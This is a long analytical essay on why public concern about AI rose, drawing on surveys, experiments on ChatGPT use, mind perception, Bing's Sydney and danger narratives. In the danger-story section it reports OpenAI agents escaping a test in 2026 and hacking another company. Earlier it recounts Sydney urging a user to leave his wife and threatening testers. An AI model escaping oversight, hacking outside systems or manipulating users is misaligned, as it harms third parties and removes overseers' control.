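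Their third prediction, that users would want more help from the state, was correct. On a five-point scale, users' support for government training schemes was 0.21 points higher. Their support for guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits was 0.14 and 0.13 points higher, though chance could explain those differences. Users also placed themselves about a third of a point further left on a political scale from 0 to 10.

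These political results are puzzling because people usually want more protection when they feel more at risk, and the users did not feel more at risk. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the users expected to gain from AI themselves but were thinking of other people who might lose. They offered this explanation only after seeing the results, and it fits poorly with what participants wrote in their own words about AI and the labour market. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about helping people who lose their jobs and slightly more about what AI cannot do. The leftward shift may also reflect a wish to seem consistent, since participants placed themselves on the political scale just after answering the questions about state support.

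The finding on fear is stronger than the explanation of the politics, but it also has limits. Participants needed their own ChatGPT account, which only 16% of the people YouGov screened had. Two thirds of the participants were men and nearly four fifths had degrees. Most were not enthusiasts, since 23% never used their account and only 30% used it weekly, and the results were much the same without the frequent users. But the experiment cannot show how someone who had avoided ChatGPT altogether would respond.

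The group without ChatGPT may also just have been in a worse mood after half an hour of hard work unaided. Half an hour with ChatGPT is also very different from watching an employer adopt the technology over several years. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) cautions that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

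If these results held in the United States, it would be even harder to attribute the 2023 rise in concern to people using ChatGPT. By that summer, 18% of Americans had tried it. If trying it lowered the share of users who saw AI as a serious threat by the same 10 points, it would have lowered the national share by nearly 2 points.

### Why users are more positive

Surveys find a much larger gap between users and other people than the experiment did. In June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society. YouGov put these users at 32% of the population and the share of all Americans who expected a positive effect at 26%. This implies a share of about 14% among people who used AI less often or not at all ((26 − 0.32 × 51) / 0.68). By the same calculation, about 56% of this group expected a negative effect, compared with 27% of weekly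 users.

The gap in positive answers is 37 points, whereas using ChatGPT in the British experiment raised positive answers by less than 9. Months of regular use could have a larger effect than half an hour. But the gap could also come from self-selection, since people who already like AI tend to use it more, and a single survey cannot separate this from the effect of use.

A Danish study did better by asking the same people twice. In spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, researchers asked 5,899 adults whether the benefits of using AI in health care outweighed the risks. In 2024 they repeated the question and also asked whether people had used ChatGPT. By then 20% had, and the researchers could look up how those users had answered in 2022.

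| Opinion in 2022 | Went on to use ChatGPT (1,195 people) | Did not (4,704 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 62% | 35% |
| Benefits equal risks | 17% | 19% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Don't know | 19% | 43% |

Before ChatGPT was released, its future users were already 27 points more likely than non-users to see mainly benefits. Someone with only a 2024 survey might have attributed that difference to using ChatGPT. The table also suggests that fear did not keep many people from trying it. In 2022, almost as many future users as non-users saw mainly risks, and the non-users stood out mostly for having no opinion.

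Over the two years, views became more cautious. The share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, while the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Both users and non-users became more cautious, but the shift was smaller among users.

People who had been unsure were the most likely to change their view after using ChatGPT. Among them, 29% of the 226 who used it came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of the 2,010 who did not. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighting the sample to resemble the region's population, the researchers estimated that users' odds of moving to "benefits" rather than staying unsure were 3.2 times those of non-users. People who already had an opinion were less likely to become unsure if they used ChatGPT, but there was no sign that using it turned sceptics into supporters or the reverse.

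Without the weighting, unsure people who used ChatGPT were more likely than non-users to move towards "risks" as well as towards "benefits", so using it may help people make up their minds more than it pushes them in one direction. The numbers are small in any case. Of the 226 unsure users, 65 came to see mainly benefits. At the non-users' rate, about 31 would have done so, a difference of 34 people, or 0.6% of the whole sample.

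The study followed users without assigning anyone to use ChatGPT, so the results may reflect who chose to use it. An unsure person curious enough to try a chatbot might have formed an opinion about AI anyway. The participants were also unusual. Their average age was about 65, roughly half had diabetes because the researchers drew them from a survey on that disease, and only 13% of ChatGPT users used it often. People can also welcome AI in a hospital while fearing it elsewhere.

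### Do bystanders worry more?

Even if using ChatGPT tends to reassure people, it could still have raised concern by frightening those who did not use it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter gets the letter and sees the chatbot's mistakes. A teacher marking essays that may not be the students' own work gets neither benefit. A copywriter whose clients have started using ChatGPT may have good reason to resent it without ever having used it. Many other people know the technology only from the news, which in 2023 included warnings from some of the scientists who had developed it.

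This would explain why American concern rose more in 2023 than use could account for. It also fits the Danish results, in which non-users' views worsened more than users' did. But a quarter of the Danish non-users had never heard of ChatGPT in 2024, so they cannot have been worried about it in particular.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea. Young adults use chatbots the most, yet they have grown steadily more concerned since 2024. In YouGov's 2023 poll on extinction, frequent users were more worried than non-users. The Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, argues that familiarity "does not breed comfort" among workers, and that heavy users are the ones who conclude that AI matters for their own jobs. Self-selection could also contribute here, because people whose work AI can do have the most reason to use it.

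A person can also be both a user of AI and a bystander to other people's use of it. A student may like having ChatGPT explain a chemistry problem and still dread looking for a job when employers have the same tool. The British experiment measured how half an hour of use affects the user, so it could not detect this worry, which depends on what everyone else does with AI. To measure that, researchers would have to give AI tools to randomly chosen workplaces or schools, then follow both the people there who used them and those who did not.

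For now, the personal-use explanation is best limited to public attention. It can explain why people talked about ChatGPT in 2023 but not GPT-3 in 2020. It does little to explain why they became more worried, or why Deep Blue didn't worry them. By 1997 anyone with a home computer could buy a chess program that would beat them, and there is no sign that losing to one made people afraid of AI.

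## Fluent language and the impression of a mind

Using ChatGPT seems to reassure most people, but a machine that talks too much like a person might still alarm them. The fluent-language explanation is that people see a mind in a machine that converses well, and that seeing a mind in it leads them to see it as a threat. Either claim could be true without the other.

Mind perception is the degree to which people credit something with thought, feeling or intention. Many psychologists divide it into agency, the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself, and experience, the capacity to feel sensations and emotions such as pain and joy (*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, 2026). People usually credit machines with more agency than experience. In an early study described in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated a social robot's agency between that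 of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but rated its capacity to feel about the same as a dead person's. The distinction matters here because a machine that can plan could work against people, while one that can suffer might need their protection.

### The ELIZA effect

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for a keyword and applied a rule attached to that word. "I am unhappy" matched the pattern "I am", so the program could put the rest of the sentence into a ready-made question and ask how long the person had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

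Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, tried the program and soon asked him to leave the room. Computer scientists now use "ELIZA effect" for people's readiness to read understanding into a program's replies. This readiness troubled Weizenbaum, mainly because people trusted ELIZA too easily.

*On Seeing Human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes a general explanation for why people see human traits in nonhuman things. People know more about being human than about anything else, so they apply that knowledge to whatever resembles a person. They do it more when they need to predict something they don't understand, and when they want company. A chatbot uses language, is hard to predict and is always available, so it should seem very human. But people who see a chatbot as human because they are lonely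 have little reason to fear it.

### What human cues add

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it at least somewhat humanlike and 75% rated it at least somewhat conscious. But when the researchers asked them to explain in their own words what had seemed human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Evidently, many people will rate a chatbot as conscious without having thought about it during the conversation.

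The researchers then varied the chatbot's manner in an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. One version had a human name, an informal tone, uneven response times and a warm, inquisitive style. Another had a robot symbol and kept to the facts. The first scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but people did not find it significantly more conscious or intelligent. They wrote more to it but did not trust it with more points in a trust game. Both versions used the same fluent model, so the experiment measured only what a friendly manner adds to fluency.

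Friendliness seems to do more than ability to create the impression of a mind. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied both in conversations with 58 people, mostly students. Going from the least to the most friendly setting raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points out of 7. Going from the least to the most competent raised trust by 2.3 points but had no detectable effect on human-likeness. An earlier survey, described in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, likewise found that a chatbot's apparent knowledge did less to make it seem conscious than emotional expression or remarks about its own thinking.

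If that is right, people had little new reason to see a mind in the reasoning models, because these improved in ability rather than warmth.

### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious?

In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly has it). Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67% chose a number above 1. That figure includes anyone who answered 2, so the headline suggests a firmer belief than the figure shows.

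A second survey shows that the belief can be weak. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans the same question in the summer of 2024. While 57% chose a number above 1, half of all participants answered 6 or lower. On similar scales, they rated ChatGPT 59 on average for abilities such as reasoning and memory, but only 12 for feelings such as fear and happiness. The average consciousness rating had fallen from about 26 to 22 in a year, although the researchers suspect that the two samples differed.

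In the first survey, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious. Colombatto said in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* that she had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see it as a tool. According to the University of Waterloo, she thought the results demonstrated "the power of language". But the 2024 survey found no clear link with general chatbot use once the researchers accounted for other kinds of AI. It did find a link with companion apps such as Replika, whose users may have already been looking for someone to talk to.

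### More mind and more threat

The best evidence that people came to see AI as both more mindlike and more threatening over the same period comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation. The institute surveyed 1,232 adults in November and December 2021 and another 1,169 between April and June 2023, according to its *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*. The figures come from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*.

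| Question | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI thinks analytically (average, 0–100) | 62.7 | 67.1 | +4.4 |
| AI is rational (average, 0–100) | 51.4 | 53.8 | +2.4 |
| AI experiences emotions (average, 0–100) | 34.3 | 36.8 | +2.5 |
| AI has feelings (average, 0–100) | 33.7 | 36.5 | +2.8 |
| AI may harm future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 |
| AI may harm people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% | +5.9 |
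| AI may harm me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% | +8.0 |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% | +3.8 |

The increases in perceived threat are clear, but the increases in perceived mind are less certain, except for analytical thinking. Based on the published standard errors, chance could explain a change of up to about 2.5 points in the other three mind ratings, though all three changes are significant in the researchers' statistical model. The increase in support for a ban narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for testing many questions. Answers to separate questions about whether machines have intentions, consciousness or minds of their own did not change significantly. Neither did the share of respondents who thought some existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, which was 19% in 2023.

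Two samples at two dates cannot show that seeing a mind made people feel threatened. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause all arrived between the surveys, and any of them could have raised both measures separately. The influence could also run the other way, if people who are frightened of a machine start to think it has intentions. Because each survey had different respondents, the results can't show whether the people who came to see more mind also became more worried.

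The increase in how much mind people attribute to AI is also probably too small to explain the whole increase in the share who feel personally threatened. The average mind rating rose by 4.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the threatened share rose by 8 percentage points. Even if the chance of feeling threatened rose in a straight line from 0% at a rating of 0 to 100% at a rating of 100, which would be an extraordinarily strong link, the higher average rating would add only 4.4 percentage points to the threatened share.

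In a supplementary survey later in 2023, people rated language models lower than AI in general on all four measures, including analytical thinking (57.7) and feelings (31.9), and only 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient. If fluent language were the main reason people see minds in machines, language models should have scored higher. The wording may explain part of the gap, because the survey defined language models as algorithms trained on massive datasets, while its definition of AI in general included robots and virtual copies of human brains.

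Perceived risk seems to matter for policy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in the 2023 data that people who saw more risk were more likely to support slowing or banning AI development, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to.

### Does a mind make a machine seem dangerous?

Experiments that directly measure how threatening an AI seems suggest that this depends on the kind of mind people think it has. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants read descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience did more to make them see a mind in the AI and care about its welfare, but autonomy did more to make it seem threatening. A chatbot that talks about its feelings may therefore seem more like a person without seeming much more dangerous.

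Still, in their 2012 paper *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies*, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people were more unnerved by a computer described as able to feel than by one described as able to plan. But finding a machine creepy is different from expecting it to do harm, and pollsters' questions resemble only the second.

Humanlike cues often make people less wary of AI. Michelle Cohn and colleagues varied whether a language model spoke aloud and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) summarises their results as showing that the more human the model seemed, the more accurate people thought its information was and the less they worried about the consequences of errors. Reani and colleagues found a similar pattern among 1,256 users of an AI financial adviser. Those who found it more human trusted it more, and so saw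 less risk in its advice. Among people who knew a lot about finance, however, a more human adviser made the advice seem riskier. Both studies concerned the risk of relying on a bad answer, and someone could trust a chatbot's investment tips while fearing what its successors might do.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the texts used human terms, such as how models "think" and make decisions, and the rest described the same facts as patterns and mechanisms. The human wording made no detectable difference to readers' views of AI's effect on society or to their fear of losing control, including the ability to turn AI off.

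Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive. They also described a chatbot in somewhat more human terms. The evidence for that change is weak, since the data were only 2.7 times as likely if it was real as if it wasn't, but it is a hint that fear can make people see more of a mind in a chatbot. None of these readers talked to a machine, so the experiment tests the effect of how people write about AI rather than how AI talks.

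### LaMDA and Sydney

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had been testing it for biased language, and published conversations in which it produced text about its emotions and its fear of being switched off. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, as *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* recounts, and Google dismissed him. According to MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers thought that if he had met such a system in the 1990s, before anyone knew how it would work, he would have given it a good chance of being conscious.

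Lemoine thought LaMDA had a mind, but he was not afraid of it. He described it to colleagues as "a sweet kid" and argued that it needed legal protection. The public doesn't seem to have been alarmed either, since Pew's measure of general concern that December was almost the same as a year earlier. But hardly anyone outside Google could talk to LaMDA, so most people had only his claim and Google's denial to judge by.

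In February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking with the chatbot that Microsoft was testing in its search engine, Bing. It called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It also threatened some other testers. Roose wrote in the *New York Times* that he was "deeply unsettled, even frightened", though he knew Sydney was not sentient. He worried that such systems might learn to persuade people to do harmful things. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

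Lemoine and Roose both talked with fluent machines. Lemoine believed the machine had a mind and felt protective of it, while Roose did not believe his had one but was frightened by what it produced. In these cases, the two steps of the explanation, belief in a mind and fear, occurred separately. Two people are not a representative sample, and no tracking question isolates the public's reaction to Sydney.

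### A machine that talks with you

Neither Watson nor GPT-3 is known to have raised public fear, which counts against the idea that fluent language is enough to cause alarm. Someone defending the idea could reply that neither held a conversation with the public, and that a machine has to respond to what a person has just said to it to seem to have a mind.

The reply has evidence behind it and is not just an excuse to save the theory. A systematic review cited in *The Embodied Hijack* found that people most reliably credit machines with beliefs and intentions when the machines both produce language and respond to input. The comments about conversational flow from participants in ten countries are consistent with this finding, and so is ELIZA, which had almost no command of language but always answered. Cicero also fits, because the people it negotiated with thought they were talking to a person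 and had no reason to credit a machine with a mind.

Fluent language explains why ChatGPT seemed to have a mind better than it explains why people became afraid. After 2023 chatbots gained many more users and natural-sounding voices, but Pew's figure for general concern did not rise. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a serious threat. Their tasks were practical, though, and a long personal conversation might have affected them differently. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues came close to testing this by giving people a warmer or a more mechanical chatbot, but they asked whether people trusted it, not whether they thought AI was dangerous.

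## Whether a release fits a familiar story of danger

Fluent language alone does not seem to frighten people, but a machine may alarm them if it reminds them of a story in which machines do harm. People have told stories about intelligent machines since ancient times. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* starts with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help him at his forge. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial servants rise up against their masters. According to a commentary in Asia Times, the story of dangerous machines that most people now know comes from the 1984 film *The Terminator*, in which an AI becomes conscious, forms intentions and turns machines against humanity.

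### The stories in circulation

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People who hope for a life free of work, for example, may also fear becoming redundant. In each pair, whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on control. A ruler with an army of machines has power over others but faces an uprising if the machines escape the ruler's control.

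Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel to find out how well the British public knew these stories. They summed up each hope and fear in a sentence and asked people who had heard of AI whether they knew the story, how they felt about it and whether it was likely to come true. On the ten-point scale for feelings, the three lowest scores counted as concerned and the three highest as excited.

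| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hope: AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Fear: people rely on machines too much, and machines replace them | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Hope: AI strengthens our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Fear: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Hope: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
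| Fear: people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Hope: AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Fear: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The idea of machines overtaking people was therefore familiar and unwelcome years before ChatGPT. But the sentence about powerful computers did not mention a rebellion, so some of the 45% may have been thinking of something milder than *The Terminator*. The sentence about replacement covered relationships as well as jobs, which the researchers call an oversight, so its 51% does not measure fear about jobs alone.

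When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned a film, a series or fiction in general. They may have absorbed ideas from fiction without remembering where they came from.

### What a danger story needs

A danger story makes a release frightening only if it has an agent with aims, a victim, a way for the harm to happen, and a loss of control. *The Terminator* has all four. Its defence system, Skynet, decides humans are a threat, everyone alive is a potential victim, the system commands weapons, and its makers cannot stop it.

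The table scores some releases on each element as 2 (clearly present), 1 (partly present) or 0 (absent). The last row covers the OpenAI agents that escaped a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked another company.

| Case | Agent with aims | Victim | Way for harm to happen | Loss of control | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
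| AlphaFold 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Image generators | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Cicero | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Many of these scores are debatable. Deep Blue gets 1 for a victim because Kasparov lost a match, but a reader who saw his defeat as a defeat for humanity might give it 2. Stable Diffusion could earn a point for loss of control, since nobody could recall it once people had downloaded it. Adding the scores also assumes that a strong element makes up for a missing one. If a story needs all four elements, multiplying the scores makes more sense, and then every case scores 0 except Cicero (2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2) and the agents of 2026 (16).

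The 2026 agents rank first by either method, which fits the apparent rise in concern that September. The rest of the ranking matches changes in concern poorly. The image generators tie with ChatGPT and GPT-4 when the scores are added, although general concern was flat after the image generators and jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Cicero scores higher than both groups, though few people had heard of it.

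The warnings of 2023, in which Geoffrey Hinton and others described a loss of control, were not part of ChatGPT or GPT-4. Counting them would raise both releases' scores by adding the element of the story they lacked, but the explanation would then be that people worry when credible experts tell them a danger story, whatever the release itself can do.

A high score also does not mean a system is dangerous. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not mean it is the greatest risk.

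### Do films make people afraid?

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction influences attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to their article for Good Authority, a political science site, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the name "killer robots", used by campaigners for a ban, affected people's views.

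Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears.

An effect that appears in only one part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance than one that appears in the whole. The researchers also could not control which films people had watched over their lives, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy stories that match their views. The Sentience Institute faced the same problem in 2023, when it found that exposure to stories about AI was among the most consistent predictors of Americans' attitudes to AI, including its risks. The experiment also does not rule out that films have an influence, since reminding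 people of *The Terminator* would have no effect if everyone already thinks of it when they hear about armed robots.

In an earlier survey, the "killer robot" label also made no difference, and Carpenter concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear that already existed. Michael Horowitz, who studies the same weapons, replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that context does matter, because support for the weapons rises when people hear that they are necessary. The two findings are compatible, since hearing why a weapon is needed gives people new information, unlike hearing a frightening name for it.

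Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. A common claim is that Americans fear robots because their films are full of murderous ones, while people in Japan and South Korea grew up with friendlier machines. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries about what feelings AI brought to mind. Worry appeared in 14% of South Korean answers, compared with 30% to 33% in the United States, Australia and Canada. South Koreans were also the most likely to call AI useful.

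Kelley and colleagues note that this fits claims about threatening media stories in English-speaking countries, but also point to South Koreans' everyday experience of robots and home automation. The survey did not include Japan or measure how each country's fiction portrays machines. France was as worried as the United States, and India and Nigeria were less worried than South Korea. The description of American fiction is also one-sided, because Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) points out that it includes many benign armed robots that nobody seems to mind. AlphaGo had alarmed South Koreans three years before the survey, whatever stories they grew up with.

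### Telling people the story directly

Researchers can give people a danger story directly instead of guessing what they took from films. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a comparison group read nothing.

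The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of effects tested. People rated present harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, as more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

A longer text can have more influence. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read articles on catastrophic risks came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. They were no more likely than before to expect AI to replace human workers, so the articles did not simply make them more pessimistic about everything. Readers also appeared to lose confidence in safety testing, but this result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the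 reading.

Nate Soares told the fullest version of the story at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, when he spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him before he took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

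The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because the median can only move by whole ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 people gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same answer.

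People new to the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than most people. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Half the audience did not complete both surveys, and those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who also co-wrote the study. Nobody surveyed them again later, so the result shows only that an hour of argument can make a receptive audience somewhat more worried immediately afterward.

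### Extinction or jobs?

People who believe a danger story may still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that years of warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of the authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to get people to act on AI risks, and the others work at a campaign agency and a think tank. They also want rules against catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction message look weak. However, the results support the kind of campaign they recommend.

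In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

A message shown 100 times, and chosen as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times, would score 0.25. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. Among adults aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked fourth of six.

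The method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people the messages about extinction or jobs moved. Each theme had only three messages, and one odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. Better-written messages about extinction might have ranked higher. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a poor basis for a political movement.

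Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with affecting public opinion. They respond that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone knew about Hiroshima. Viewers could therefore already picture how the harm would happen, which is hard to do with a takeover by AI.

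These results are compatible with the Harvard survey, because Kestin and Soares asked how likely a catastrophe was, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act. Someone could leave the talk convinced that extinction is likely and still sign a petition about jobs. The warnings of September 2026 show that an extinction story can attract enormous attention, but they don't show that it can keep people's attention.

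### A story that was already there

The main problem with the danger-story explanation is that the story was available long before concern jumped in 2023, so it cannot by itself explain the jump. Journalists told it about Deep Blue in 1997. In 2019 OpenAI said that GPT-2 was too risky to release in full. At about the same time, *Scary Robots* found that 44% of its respondents were familiar with the idea of computers becoming more powerful than people. Neither Deep Blue nor GPT-2 is known to have caused lasting public fear.

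A familiar story of danger is therefore not enough to cause alarm, and it may not be necessary either. AlphaGo shocked South Korea even though it would score about the same as Deep Blue on the four elements, with no way to harm anyone and no loss of control.

The story is also easy to fit to the outcome afterwards. Anyone who scores these releases today knows which ones came before a rise in concern, and can find an element of the story that Deep Blue lacked or an extra one that ChatGPT had. A fairer test would ask people who have not seen the polls to score short descriptions of the releases, without names or dates.

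Researchers could also assign the scores before the next poll. On the scale used here, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gets 1 for a victim, because mathematicians may lose work, and 1 for a way to do harm, because of the worry about code-breaking. The total of 2 predicts little or no rise in concern. YouGov could check this by repeating its question about AI's effects on society, although other AI news since the proof would make the result harder to interpret.
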